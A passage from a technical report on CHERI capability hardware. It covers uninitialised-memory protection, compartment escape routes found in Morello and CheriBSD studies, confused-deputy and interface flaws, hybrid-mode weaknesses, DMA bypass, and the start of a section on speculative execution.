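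Many 64-bit systems use only 48 bits of the address, so the design stores a compressed form of the operation bound *o* in the other 16. Four permission bits, which the CHERI specification leaves for software to define, determine which rule the processor applies. The prototype's compression limits the size of the objects it can track.

On an ordinary CHERI processor, a write changes memory but not the capability. In this design, a write must also update *o* in the capability, so two copies of the same capability can hold different records of what the program has written. The compiler therefore has to keep one copy up to date and use it for every write. When the designers turned off this part of the compiler, 119 of 560 correct test programs raised false alarms.

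With it turned on, the prototype caught the error in all 560 faulty programs and raised six false alarms. In each false alarm, the program copied an uninitialised variable but never used the copy. Warnings from two standard compilers caught at most 173 of the 560 errors.

The extra hardware increased the processor's logic by 2 percent. Programs ran about 3.5 percent slower than with CHERI alone, almost entirely because of the compiler changes. These figures come from one small benchmark on a simple research processor, so they are a weak guide to the overhead on a server.

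The operation bound assumes that a program fills memory from beginning to end. A program that sets the last field of a structure first may get a false alarm when it reads that field. Programmers can avoid this by clearing the structure first or setting its fields in order.

The designers aim to cover vulnerabilities that Microsoft's researchers found CHERI does not mitigate by default. CHERI's default protections mitigate 31 percent of Microsoft's 2019 vulnerabilities. Revocation would have mitigated another 24 percent, and at least 12 percent more involved uninitialised memory. Together these make up the two thirds quoted earlier for CHERI with more advanced features. The prototype's tests used small artificial programs, not the vulnerabilities behind the 12 percent.

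### Zeroing memory instead

A simpler defence is to fill memory with zeros before a new owner receives it. This removes both old data and old capabilities, and needs no new hardware. Wang and colleagues call it best practice for CHERI systems, but note that some research allocators have not done it, presumably because of the overhead.

Zeroing memory takes longer for larger allocations, while setting an operation bound takes the same time for any size. In a test with an embedded allocator, conditional capabilities added about 0.1 percent to the time that CHERI already needed. For stack variables, published estimates of the slowdown from automatic zeroing range from about 1 to 35 percent, depending on the program.

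Zeroing also leaves the programming error in place. If the chat server does not set a session's user ID, zeroing gives it the value 0, which belongs to the administrator. A conditional capability would stop the server when it read the field. Wang and colleagues cite two real bugs, in the image libraries OpenJPEG (CVE-2025-54874) and libjxl (CVE-2025-12474), in which zeroing would only make the program take a different wrong path.

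Zeroing memory stops an attacker from reading old secrets or leftover capabilities about as well as conditional capabilities do, so much of Microsoft's 12 percent may not need new hardware. Conditional capabilities help most when zero is a dangerous value, but the fault they raise on a forbidden read gives an attacker a way to crash the program. Mon CHÉRI suggests that the processor could return zero instead of faulting, which would keep the program running but bring back the problem of zero being dangerous.

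Compatibility with existing software may be a bigger obstacle than speed. PoisonCap has an optional rule against reading heap memory before writing to it, applied in 16-byte units. The rule caught all 176 relevant errors in the Juliet tests without a false alarm. But when Wang and colleagues turned it on for CheriBSD, existing programs faulted because they copied partly filled buffers in full or read partly initialised structures.

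## Compromise within and between compartments

Most of the attacks described so far exploit a flaw in non-malicious code. An attacker who already runs code inside a compartment can use any capability there in any way the hardware permits. What the attacker can do therefore depends on which capabilities the compartment can get.

### What a compartment can reach

The attacker starts with the capabilities in the processor's registers. Some of these cover memory that contains further capabilities, which the attacker can load and follow in the same way:

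> *R*₀ = the valid capabilities in the registers
>
> *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ plus every capability that code can load, narrow or unseal by using *R*ₖ

The reachable set is complete when another step adds nothing new, which makes it a closure in the mathematical sense. To load a capability, code needs an unsealed capability that covers the memory being loaded from and has permission to load capabilities. CHERI keeps this permission separate from the permission to read ordinary data.

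Suppose a photo-sharing server runs its picture decoder in a compartment. Leaving aside the decoder's own code, stack and variables, six objects matter:

| Object | Capabilities stored in it |
|---|---|
| Picture | None |
| Output buffer | None |
| Upload record | Picture, account |
| Account | Configuration |
| Configuration | Signing key |
| Signing key | None |

The server gives the decoder one capability to the picture and one to the output buffer. Neither object contains capabilities, so the decoder can reach only those two objects. If an attacker uses a malicious picture to take over the decoder, they can corrupt the output but can't read anyone's account.

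Now suppose the server reused old memory for the output buffer without clearing it, and the buffer still holds a capability to the upload record. The attacker can load that capability and follow the record to the account, the account to the configuration, and the configuration to the signing key. This one leaked capability increases the number of objects the attacker can reach from two to six.

If the leaked capability lacked permission to load capabilities, the attacker could read the upload record, including the account's address, but could not use that address as a pointer, so the set would grow only to three. If the configuration contained a sealed capability to the signing key, the attacker could copy it but not read the key, unless the attacker could also reach the authority to unseal it. The number of objects in the set is a poor measure of the damage, because a leaked capability to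 the signing key alone would add just one object, but probably the most valuable one.

*Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues) proves that, during normal execution, code cannot enlarge the set of capabilities it can reach. The proof covers all 62,000 lines of Arm's instruction set specification. It assumes that the mapping of virtual addresses to physical memory stays fixed and that no external debugger is active. It does not cover timing, and *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI* (Fuchs, 2025) shows that speculative execution can leak a secret from one protection domain to another. The proof also does not cover software's choices about which capabilities to give to whom, which caused most of the failures described below.

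### Libraries as compartments

CHERI does not protect anything in a compartment from that compartment's own code, so how much damage an attacker can do depends on what the programmer put there. The CheriBSD tutorial *Library compartmentalization* uses a small program that checks a password. The correct password is in the same program file as the code that handles input, so an attacker who takes over the input code can read it. The tutorial's fix is to move the input code into a separate library, which CheriBSD can run in its own compartment.

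CheriBSD calls this feature c18n, short for "compartmentalization". It relies on the dynamic linker, which loads a program's libraries and connects calls between them. When c18n is on, each library has its own stack, and a call from one library to another passes through trusted code that switches compartments. Programmers usually don't have to change their source code. Gao, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI*, tested thousands of C and C++ programs and had to adapt only one, the JavaScript engine V8.

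Large applications such as the Chromium browser regularly have more than 500 compartments in a single process, while Intel's comparable mechanism supports at most 16. But programmers usually divide code into libraries for convenience, not to keep secrets apart, so a library may contain both a risky parser and the data an attacker wants. Gao and colleagues also let developers write policies that split a library into smaller compartments, but someone has to decide where to divide it.

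### A malicious library

Guzairov and colleagues tested how well such compartments resist attacks on Morello boards running the operating systems Morello Linux and CheriBSD. They assumed that an attacker already controls one unprivileged library in a program, for instance because someone tampered with it before the developer downloaded it. The attacker wants to read or change data belonging to the main program or to another library.

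The malicious library could call common system functions, including those that allocate memory and load other libraries. The study excluded attacks on the kernel or the hardware. It also excluded direct system calls, such as a request to run another program, and special files through which Linux exposes a process's memory. A real attacker would probably try those too, so the results do not cover every way out of a compartment.

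CheriBSD's manual page *compartmentalization, c18n* assumes a slightly different attacker, who can exploit flaws in application code to run any code they like, but it trusts the tools that build and distribute the software. Once the attacker is running code, the two situations are much the same. The main difference is that someone who writes a malicious library can choose which system functions it imports, while an attacker who takes over an honest library is limited to the ones it already uses.

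The study's main tool was a program that computes the reachable set. It starts from one capability, searches the memory it covers for other capabilities, and does the same for each one it finds. It records which regions it has searched so that it doesn't search them again. This search is easier with capabilities than with ordinary pointers because the program can check each capability's validity, bounds and permissions.

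Guzairov and colleagues tried four routes:

| Route | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with separate stacks and revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in old stack frames | Worked | Separate stacks stopped it |
| Linker data returned by `dlopen` | Worked | Worked |
| Leftover capabilities in heap memory | Worked | Worked |
| Retained pointers to freed memory | Worked | Revocation stopped it |

On Morello Linux, the library shared a stack with the rest of the program, so it could read what earlier function calls had left there. In one test, it found a capability covering the standard C library's code. Another test used a Morello Linux example program that protects an encryption key by sealing the capability to it. The authority to unseal that capability was still in an old stack frame, and the library used it to read the key.

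On CheriBSD without c18n, the same search found useful data capabilities, but the code capabilities were sentries, which the library could not alter. With c18n on, the library had its own stack, and the search found no way out of the compartment.

**Linker data.** A running program can call `dlopen` to load another library. The function returns a handle, which the program is supposed only to pass back to the linker in later calls. On both systems, the handle was an ordinary capability to the linker's internal record for that library. The record contained a further capability to the library's memory. On CheriBSD, the records also formed a list, so an attacker could reach every loaded library and the main program from a single handle. The attacker needs some way to call `dlopen`, and this route does not exist in a program that has all its libraries built in.

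The malicious library repeatedly allocated heap memory and searched it for capabilities left by a previous owner. This worked on both systems, but how much an attacker gains depends on what the program stored there. The published Morello Linux test was easier than a real attack because the library knew the address of the freed block it was looking for. The sealed key in the example program was safe from this attack because neither the key nor the authority to unseal it had been on the heap.

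In the retained-pointer attack, the library allocated many blocks, freed them and kept the capabilities. On Morello Linux, it could later use those capabilities to access data that the main program had placed in the same memory. Revocation prevented this on CheriBSD.

### Finding a private key

Guzairov and colleagues then combined `dlopen` with their search to steal a private key on CheriBSD. The main program generated the key with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and called the malicious library without giving it the key. The malicious library called `dlopen` and followed the linker's records to the other libraries. One of the capabilities it could reach through the threading library covered two megabytes of heap, including a copy of the key.

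The key had its own capability, with bounds of only 896 bytes, but these didn't protect it because the attacker had found a wider capability to the same bytes. Bounds restrict only the capability they belong to. Sealing the key's capability would not have been enough either, because it would have prevented reads through that capability but not through any other that covered the key.

The demonstration was easier because the researchers used a debugger to find roughly where the key was, and because the key was stored as text with a recognisable heading. They expect that an attacker could also find a key stored as plain binary data, though with more difficulty.

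They blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers, not the CHERI architecture. This is fair, because the library never forged or widened a capability. It only used capabilities that trusted software had left accessible to it, which is consistent with the Morello proof. But the distinction makes little practical difference to someone who relies on the compartment to protect a private key.

### The confused deputy

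An attacker may not need to escape the compartment. Compartments have to call one another to do useful work, and each call passes control to code with different authority. If the attacker can trick that code into misusing its authority, the code becomes a confused deputy.

Suppose the photo-sharing server now keeps a signing key for each account in a separate compartment. The compartment's only function takes an account number and some text and returns the signed text. An attacker who controls another compartment calls this function with somebody else's account number. The signing compartment looks up the key through its own capability, within bounds, and signs the text. The attacker never sees the key but gets a valid signature, which may be all the attack needs.

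CHERI helps more when the argument is a pointer, because the signing compartment can use the caller's own capability to access memory, as a kernel can with a user's buffer. A number, a file name or a command carries no such authority, so the compartment that receives it has to decide whether the caller is entitled to what it requests.

*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when developers divide existing programs into compartments. Code that used to receive calls only from trusted parts of the same program may now receive them from an attacker. The researchers built a tool that feeds corrupted data across possible compartment boundaries in both directions. It found 629 potential vulnerabilities in 39 scenarios involving 25 applications.

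That total includes forged pointers and false lengths, many of which CHERI would stop, so it does not measure how many such flaws would remain on a CHERI system. The study is more useful for explaining how these attacks work.

### Unchecked arguments and callbacks

One of the flaws was in ImageMagick, an image-processing program that uses the Ghostscript library to read some documents. Ghostscript has had many serious vulnerabilities, so an existing tool ran it in a sandbox. But ImageMagick also gave Ghostscript a callback, a function it could call to report messages. The callback copied a message to a place Ghostscript specified, using the length Ghostscript gave without checking it. A compromised Ghostscript could therefore make ImageMagick write anywhere in its own memory, which made the sandbox useless.

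On CHERI, Ghostscript would have to supply valid capabilities, and the copy could not go past their bounds. Ghostscript could still crash ImageMagick by passing a capability that was too small or had no tag. The exception would then occur in ImageMagick's code, even though Ghostscript supplied the bad value.

A function's other arguments can be harmful even if every pointer is valid. A function that prints a message may interpret certain characters in it as formatting instructions, so a caller that controls the message can change what the function does. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that CHERI addresses some symptoms of corrupted objects but can't protect against them completely, because some attacks of this kind don't access memory outside an object's bounds.

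A malicious compartment can misuse a library through the order of its calls as well as through their arguments. The library may expect callers to run a setup function before the one that does the work. The compartment can reverse that order, or call the second function again after the library has shut down. CHERI may catch the error if the function then uses a missing pointer, but if it only uses a flag or number with the wrong value, every access may pass CHERI's checks.

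### Changing data after the check

Compartments often share memory to avoid copying large amounts of data. Suppose a compartment asks a server for account 7 by writing the account number in a shared buffer. The server reads the number to check that the compartment may read that account, then reads it again to find the account. If an attacker who controls the compartment changes the number from 7 to 0 between the two reads, the server returns account 0 without checking that the compartment may read it.

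Both reads are within bounds, and the attacker has a valid capability to write to the buffer. Removing write permission from the server's own copy of the capability would not help, because the attacker's copy would still have it.

The usual solution is for the server to copy the request into private memory, then check and use only the copy. Copying large requests takes extra time. The copy must include everything the server's decision depends on, including any data the request points to. Locks in shared memory are harder to protect because the attacker can change the lock itself. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no existing system that solved this, and concluded that developers would have to redesign how the compartments work together.

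### The kernel as a deputy

A compartment may also be able to reach data through system calls that it cannot reach through its capabilities. When a library tries to open a file, the kernel usually checks the rights of the whole process, not those of the library. A picture decoder with no capability to the server's password file in memory may still be able to read the file from disk if it can call `open`.

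CheriBSD's manual for release 25.03 states that compartments may make arbitrary system calls to gain privileges (CheriBSD describes the work as "experimental"). The current CheriBSD manual lists `open` and `ptrace`, which can modify a process's state, among the functions that give a compartment too much power. It recommends denying compartments most of these functions and auditing the remaining uses. This is sensible, but many libraries have good reasons to open files. A developer may then have to add a small trusted component that opens only certain files for the library, and that component can itself become a confused deputy.

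Code can escape its compartment more directly through a signal handler. When the kernel interrupts a program to deliver a signal, the handler can receive the contents of the registers at that moment. If the program was running another compartment's code, those registers contain that compartment's capabilities. The handler can therefore start its search from the other compartment's reachable set, and may also change the registers before the interrupted code continues.

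Some language features also operate across compartment boundaries. In C, `longjmp` returns a program directly to an earlier point, abandoning the function calls in between. C++ exceptions can have a similar effect. If some of the abandoned calls belonged to another compartment, that compartment may lose data it needed or never finish an operation it had begun.

### Compartments with a proof

CHERIoT takes a stricter approach than CheriBSD. When developers build the system, they fix the list of functions that each compartment may call, and all calls between compartments go through a small privileged component called the switcher. *Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the switcher keeps compartments isolated. The proof covers an idealised version of CHERIoT, with a switcher of about 150 lines of assembly code.

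In one example, a trusted compartment has two variables, *b* and *c*. It lends *b* to one unknown compartment, then sets *b* to 42 and lends *c* to another. The proof shows that *b* is still 42 when the second loan ends, whatever code the unknown compartments contain. This is true only if neither unknown compartment can call the other. Otherwise, the borrower of *b* could pass its capability to the borrower of *c*, which could then change *b*. An auditor can check this condition against the fixed list of permitted calls.

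But the borrower of *b* may keep its capability after the call and could use it the next time it runs. To make a loan temporary, a CHERIoT program can use a local capability, which code can store only in registers or on the stack. CHERIoT also has a "deep" version that makes any capability loaded through it local. The switcher clears the borrower's part of the stack when the call returns, so the borrower has nowhere left to keep the capability. Otherwise, the borrower could leave a copy on the stack and find it again during the next call, much as the malicious library did on Morello Linux.

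The proof means developers no longer have to take the switcher's design on trust, but it does not make every interface safe. A correct switcher would still deliver the request to sign text for somebody else's account, because the call is permitted and its argument is valid.

### Sealed handles, clean memory and simpler interfaces

For the `dlopen` flaw, Guzairov and colleagues propose that the linker seal each handle before returning it. CHERIoT's *introducing sealed types* (2025) shows that unsealing with the wrong key produces an untagged value, so the linker could also detect a false handle. The change should not affect well-behaved programs, because they never read the contents of the handle.

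Attackers must not be able to obtain the authority to unseal, as the key left on Morello Linux's stack shows. Even without that authority, they may be able to misuse a sealed handle, because it proves only that the right component issued it. If an attacker obtains another user's genuine handle, or causes a compartment that has one to use it, unsealing will succeed.

Filardo and colleagues' design for revocation already clears heap memory before reuse, but the allocator tested on CheriBSD apparently did not, since the search there found leftover capabilities. Guzairov and colleagues also suggest separate allocators for trusted and untrusted code, which would use more memory and might still leak a capability from one to the other. On the stack, a programmer can clear sensitive capabilities by hand, but the compiler may remove the clearing code because the program never reads those bytes again.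 A separate stack for each compartment is more reliable, though it does nothing about capabilities in the heap or the linker's records.

None of these measures helps against a confused deputy; that requires better interfaces. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no correlation between the size of an interface and the number of flaws in it, so offering fewer functions may not make an interface safer. The complexity of the objects that crossed the boundary mattered more, and a handful of objects often accounted for most of the flaws. An interface that passes a few plain numbers may therefore be safer than one with a single function that takes a large structure full of pointers. Some of the interfaces they tested had no flaws of this kind, but fixing others would have meant redesigning part of the program.

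### What CheriBSD has fixed

The `dlopen` flaw appears to remain, as the current and development versions of CheriBSD's manual both still list it as a known issue for future releases. Any compartment can also still access any other compartment's thread-local variables, which are variables that each thread has its own copy of.

According to the release notes for CheriBSD 26.07, from July 2026, function pointers from C and C++ code now always go through an extra layer that makes calls switch compartments when they should. This protection was optional in release 25.03, and it does not cover all function pointers from assembly code. The new release also changes how programs store thread-local variables, so that a later version can separate them. The notes do not mention a fix for `dlopen` or any change to how the heap clears memory, and they describe library compartments as "neither complete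 nor intended to be secure".

A more finished version may ship in standard FreeBSD. According to the CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*, developers plan to add linker-based compartments between October 2026 and February 2027, in time for FreeBSD 16.0 in December 2027.

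## Hybrid code and software with broad authority

Code in a compartment can reach all the memory covered by the widest capability available to it. In hybrid code, where most pointers are still plain integers, that capability is usually the default data capability, which may cover the whole process. Pure-capability code does not need the default data capability, but the kernel and a few other trusted components still hold capabilities to very large areas of memory. Devices such as network cards can access memory without using capabilities.

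### How an integer pointer gets its authority

In pure-capability code, a load or store instruction names a register that holds a capability, which provides both the address and the authority to access it. In hybrid code the register holds only an address, so the authority has to come from somewhere else. RISC-V International's draft sets out the steps:

1. A bit in the program counter's capability puts the processor in integer mode.
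2. The processor takes the address from the register that the instruction names.
3. It takes the tag, bounds and permissions from the default data capability, which has its own register.
4. It applies the access rule to this combination.

Every ordinary load and store therefore has the same bounds, whichever object the programmer meant to access. These bounds must be wide enough for the program to run, and the draft allows them to cover all of memory.

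A payment terminal might store a shop's name in a 32-byte buffer at 0x9000 and the largest refund it will give right after it, at 0x9020. If an attacker submits a 33-byte name and the program copies it without checking the length, the last byte goes to 0x9020.

If the terminal runs hybrid code, its default data capability might cover 0x1000 to 0x100000. The write is within those bounds, so it succeeds and replaces the lowest byte of the refund limit, which can raise the limit from 50 to 255. In pure-capability code, the buffer's own capability ends at 0x9020. The write would end at 0x9021, so the processor raises an exception and the limit stays at 50.

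Integer pointers also have no tags. A longer overflow can replace one with any number, and the program can then access that address if it is within the default data capability's bounds. An attacker can also forge return addresses within the program counter capability's bounds, which makes return-oriented programming possible again. Revocation doesn't invalidate integer pointers to freed memory, because its sweeps only check for tagged capabilities.

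### Going round a narrow capability

Suppose the terminal's developers mark the pointer to the hybrid program's signing key as a capability and leave the program's other pointers as integers. The key occupies 0x9040 to 0x905F, and the capability has exactly those bounds and no write permission.

| Attempted access | Through the marked pointer | Through an integer pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the key at 0x9040 | Allowed | Allowed |
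| Overwrite the key at 0x9040 | Exception | Allowed |
| Read past the key at 0x9060 | Exception | Allowed |
| Read at 0x100000 | Exception | Exception |

Narrow bounds on one capability do not restrict other ways of reaching the same memory, as with the private key stolen from a CheriBSD program. An attacker who controls any integer pointer can set it to 0x9040, the key's address, and read or replace the key.

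An attacker who already runs code in the process does not need a stray pointer. User programs can read the register that holds the default data capability, so the attacker can copy the capability and use it like any other. It is one of the capabilities the attacker starts with and can use to gain further access.

The default data capability also matters for pure-capability programs if the processor supports both integer and capability modes. Their normal code never uses it, but malicious code could copy it or switch the processor to integer mode. The operating system therefore has to clear the register that holds it, or at least narrow the capability, before starting a pure-capability program.

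### Shrinking or removing the default data capability

A small default data capability can confine old code without recompiling it. For example, before the terminal calls an old picture library, a wrapper could set the default data capability to cover only 0x20000 to 0x30000 and limit the program counter to the library's code. The library's machine code needs no changes as long as it stays within those limits.

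An overflow can still corrupt anything in the library's 65,536 bytes, and an attacker may take over the library completely. But the attacker can't reach the key at 0x9040 or widen the default data capability, because they can only load the register with capabilities the library already has.

The wrapper has to avoid leaving other capabilities in registers or in the library's memory. Code in integer mode can still use CHERI's capability instructions, so the library could use such a capability to escape its area. The wrapper also has to copy each picture into that area and treat the results as untrusted.

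If the default data capability has no tag, every load or store through an integer pointer fails. Old code then stops working, so removing the tag is a good way to find integer pointers that developers have overlooked. RISC-V's hybrid mode is optional, so a chip designer can also leave out both integer mode and the default data capability.

### Where integer pointers survive

CheriBSD ran pure-capability programs on a hybrid kernel for years. Li and colleagues date the first kernel support for such programs to late 2013, and most of the work on a pure-capability kernel to between late 2020 and mid-2021. Until then, developers focused on marking the kernel pointers that referred to programs' memory.

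The hybrid kernel could therefore stay within the bounds of a buffer that a program passed to it, but it had no such protection against overflows between its own objects. An attacker who exploited one could read or change any program's memory, including that of pure-capability programs. Both kinds of kernel have remained in use, and Watson and colleagues describe graphics drivers for CheriBSD that work with either. A security result for CheriBSD may depend on which kernel the tester used.

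*Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) notes that where hybrid and pure-capability code meet, at least one side has to translate pointers. Converting a capability to an integer discards its bounds and permissions. To convert the integer back, the software has to derive a new capability from a broader one and choose its bounds, but the address does not include the object's size.

A pure-capability program can't directly use a library compiled for integer pointers, because the program's pointers are twice as wide. A company without the library's source code must run it as hybrid code behind a wrapper. The library then has no bounds on individual objects, no tags on its pointers and no revocation.

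The compiler does not set bounds automatically in hand-written assembly. If the assembly uses capability instructions, the processor still checks the capabilities that callers pass in, but the programmer has to set the bounds of any new objects. If it uses integer instructions, only the default data capability bounds its data accesses.

The *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) lists just-in-time compilers, along with dynamic linkers, among the exceptions to the rule that CHERI requires few source changes. Recompiling a JavaScript engine turns the engine's own pointers into capabilities but does not change the machine code that the engine generates while running. If that code still uses integer pointers, an error in it can affect everything the default data capability covers, even though the rest of the engine is pure-capability code. Gutstein's work on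 JavaScriptCore suggests that developers can adapt at least a simple just-in-time compiler without great difficulty.

### Morello's benchmark build

One kind of mixed code exists only because of a limitation in Morello. Morello's processor predicts where a jump will go, but not how the jump will change the program counter's bounds. Later instructions that depend on those bounds have to wait, which particularly slows calls between libraries. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Morello microarchitectural limitations*, the limitation is due to the prototype's tight schedule, and production hardware should be able to fix it.

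To estimate how fast such hardware might be, the researchers created a benchmark build that gives the program counter the same wide bounds throughout the program and replaces capability jumps with integer jumps. Function pointers and return addresses still take up as much memory as capabilities, but the jump instructions use only the address, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *ABIs, code generation, and compilation*.

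Data accesses keep their bounds checks, but code pointers lose most of their protection. If an attacker overwrites a return address with plain bytes, the write clears its tag, as it would in pure-capability code. But an integer jump does not check the tag, so the program jumps to the address the attacker chose. The attacker still needs a bug that gets past the bounds checks to reach the return address.

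CTSRD-CHERI warns against using this build for security analysis. It also warns against using P128, a build in which pointers are 128 bits wide but the program uses only the integer part. P128 offers no more protection than hybrid code, so 128-bit pointers are not evidence that CHERI is protecting a program.

The distinction also matters for claims about speed. In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) tested 20 programs on Morello in hybrid, pure-capability and benchmark builds, and found that CHERI's overhead ranged from negligible to 1.65 times. The benchmark build's speed may be a fair estimate for a future processor, but a Morello user can't get that speed with full protection for jumps.

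### Trusted code with wide capabilities

Some code needs wide capabilities even when every pointer is a capability. A heap allocator must be able to return a capability for any free block, and because it can't widen a capability, it has to start with one that covers the whole heap. The dynamic linker needs access to every library it loads, which is why its records were so useful to the malicious library on CheriBSD.

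The kernel has the most authority. Early in boot, it sets up root capabilities that cover the kernel and user address spaces, and derives smaller capabilities from them. Li and colleagues note that the kernel can also use its roots to create sentries. An attacker who gains control of code that holds a root capability can derive capabilities from it as the kernel does.

*CAPIO* (2025) uses sealed capabilities as proof of permission in a system that lets programs use devices without going through the kernel. The paper argues that even an attacker who exploits a kernel vulnerability can't forge these capabilities without the capability that authorises sealing. This holds if the attacker has only limited access to the kernel, but an attacker who reaches a sufficiently powerful root capability may be able to obtain the sealing authority too.

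FreeBSD's kernel can access all physical memory through a region of virtual memory called the direct map. A driver that has the physical address of a device's registers uses a macro to get a pointer to them. The macro has no parameter for the number of bytes the driver needs, so in CheriBSD it returns a capability to the entire direct map.

CheriBSD's developers added another macro that returns a capability to a single page. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of the wide macro and found that developers had converted 107 of them to the page-sized one, leaving 294, or nearly three quarters.

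Suppose a device has sixteen 4-byte registers at the start of a 4,096-byte page, and its driver accepts a register number from an outsider without checking it. The valid numbers are 0 to 15. With exact bounds, number 16 would cause a fault. With the page-sized macro, every number up to 1,023 works, so the driver can reach unrelated data or registers on the same page. With the wide macro, a large enough number can let the driver reach another program's memory.

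Physical memory also contains the page tables, which map virtual addresses to physical ones. The proof that code on Morello can't enlarge its reachable set assumes that this mapping stays fixed. An attacker who could write to the page tables through the direct map would break that assumption without forging a capability.

To exploit one of these 294 uses in CheriBSD, an attacker also needs a bug that gives them some control over the address or over what the driver does with the pointer, so the uses are not vulnerabilities in themselves. A few callers may need access to more than one page. Still, a small mistake in any of these places could have large consequences, and reviewers have a finite list to work through, whereas in a hybrid kernel they would have to worry about every integer pointer.

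Li and colleagues also mention Bhyve, FreeBSD's virtual machine monitor, which has its own root capabilities with wide access to virtual memory. Bhyve runs other operating systems, so a flaw in how it handles their requests could let a hostile guest use that access.

Trusted code can also grant too much authority by miscalculating a capability's bounds. When CheriBSD starts a program, the kernel copies the program's path onto the new stack. It measures the path, reserves that many bytes, rounds the address down to a multiple of 16 and sets bounds equal to the path's length.

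The path `/bin/ls` takes eight bytes, including the zero at the end. If the free part of the stack ends at 0xF000, the kernel subtracts 8 to get 0xEFF8 and rounds down to 0xEFF0. The capability should cover 0xEFF0 to 0xEFF8.

If a bug made the kernel reserve the right amount of space but pass a length of 64 when it set the bounds, the capability would extend to 0xF030 and include 48 bytes of whatever is stored above 0xF000. The processor would allow this because the kernel's original capability covers the whole area and the hardware has no record of the path's length.

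The actual code uses the same length for both steps, and Li and colleagues describe errors of this kind as hypothetical.

### Devices that bypass the processor

CHERI checks the memory accesses the processor makes when running instructions, but many devices can also read and write memory themselves through direct memory access (DMA). Markettos, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Position Paper*, point out that DMA becomes a way to bypass CHERI once the processor is protected. An attacker might plug in a malicious device or take over an existing one. For example, bad packets sent over the air could compromise a phone's Wi-Fi controller, which the attacker could then use against the main processor.

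A malicious device cannot always write to memory directly. In CVE-2020-7459, a USB network adapter could make FreeBSD's driver write past the end of a packet buffer. USB devices send messages and do not choose memory addresses, so the processor copied the data. CHERI can stop that overflow because the driver's write goes through a capability.

An attacker might try to use DMA to change the bounds of a stored capability while leaving its tag set. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) reports that Morello prevents accelerators (processors for specialised tasks) from writing valid capabilities. Without further protection, a device could still change ordinary data such as the terminal's refund limit.

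Its writes do not go through a capability, so it could also overwrite machine instructions, which have no tags. An attacker who replaced part of the kernel's code this way could use every capability the kernel holds, including its root capabilities.

The standard defence is an input–output memory management unit, or IOMMU, which checks each memory access by a device against a page table. Markettos and colleagues report that operating systems have often used IOMMUs poorly, probably because they slow the system, and many embedded systems don't have one. Stark, Markettos and Moore (2025), in *De/centralized capabilities for DMA protection*, add that an IOMMU protects memory only in units of 4 KiB or more. If a 1,500-byte network packet shares a 4,096-byte page with other data, the network card can access the other 2,596 bytes too.

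Cheng and colleagues describe the problem with two sets of addresses. For each pointer that a task uses, *b* is the memory allocated for it and *c* is the memory that the hardware lets the task reach through it. A working system always has

> *b* ⊆ *c*,

and any addresses in *c* but not in *b* are available to an attacker. For a 1,500-byte buffer, the existing and proposed protections compare as follows:

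| Protection | What an accelerator task can reach |
|---|---|
| None | All of memory |
| IOMMU | The whole page, at least 4,096 bytes |
| Protection built into one type of accelerator | All the memory assigned to the task |
| CapChecker | The 1,500-byte buffer |

CapChecker is a hardware unit that Cheng and colleagues designed to sit between an accelerator and memory. A driver on the main processor gives it a capability for each buffer. CapChecker stores each capability in a table with a task number and a pointer number. When the accelerator requests memory access, CapChecker finds the matching entry and checks the request against the capability's bounds and permissions. If the check fails, CapChecker blocks the request and sets an error flag.

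The accelerator needs no changes, and the average slowdown in tests was 1.4 percent. But the design relies on the driver to remove a buffer's entry before the system reuses the memory. It also assumes that accelerators don't allocate memory themselves, which rules out graphics processors. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) lists dynamic memory management as future work.

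*All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) describes CapChecker as a harness around untrusted peripherals. This goes further than the 2025 security analysis, which assumed that an attacker could control the code on an accelerator but not the hardware itself. A malicious chip might, for example, misreport which task was making a request, so the safety of the harness depends on who assigns the task numbers.

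### Adding protection in stages

Defenders of hybrid mode can reply that it helps organisations make the transition to CHERI, since few could recompile all their software at once. Watson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers could recompile critical components to use capabilities throughout and enclose the rest largely unmodified. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* describes the extension as fully binary compatible with existing RISC-V code.

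CheriBSD's hybrid kernel let developers run pure-capability programs about seven years before serious work began on a pure-capability kernel. During that time, an overflow in one of those programs would still have caused a fault, even though an attack on the kernel could have bypassed the protection.

Security does not improve in proportion to the number of pointers converted to capabilities. If developers convert 99 pointers out of 100 and leave the default data capability wide, they prevent many accidental overflows, but an attacker who controls the last integer pointer can still reach everything the other 99 refer to. Narrowing the default data capability around an old library contains an attack better, even if the library keeps all its integer pointers. Hybrid mode is therefore much more useful for enclosing whole components than for protecting selected pointers.

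CHERI's developers have become more cautious about hybrid code. Their programming guide now states that hybrid code provides "little or no memory protection" and does not generally recommend it. The developers have mainly used it in system software that connects pure-capability programs with older code. RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* lists a substantial rewrite of the definition of hybrid mode and a new appendix on how developers should use it.

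The transition could also stall. Processors with hybrid support typically start in integer mode so that old software can run unchanged. A manufacturer could therefore sell a device with a CHERI processor without ever recompiling its software or narrowing the default data capability. Such a device would be about as easy to exploit as a conventional machine. Buyers need to ask which parts of the software are pure-capability code and how much memory the default data capability covers for the rest.

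## Speculative execution that crosses capability bounds

The access rule governs every memory access that a program completes. During speculative execution, a processor also starts many accesses that it never completes. If it guessed wrongly about which instructions to run, it cancels them but does not restore the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. An attacker can therefore work out what the cancelled instructions loaded by measuring how long memory accesses take.

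Researchers published the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in early 2018. In a Spectre attack, the processor wrongly predicts what the program will do next. In a Meltdown attack, it runs an instruction that will fail, and later instructions use the result before the failure takes effect.

### From a wrong guess to a stolen byte

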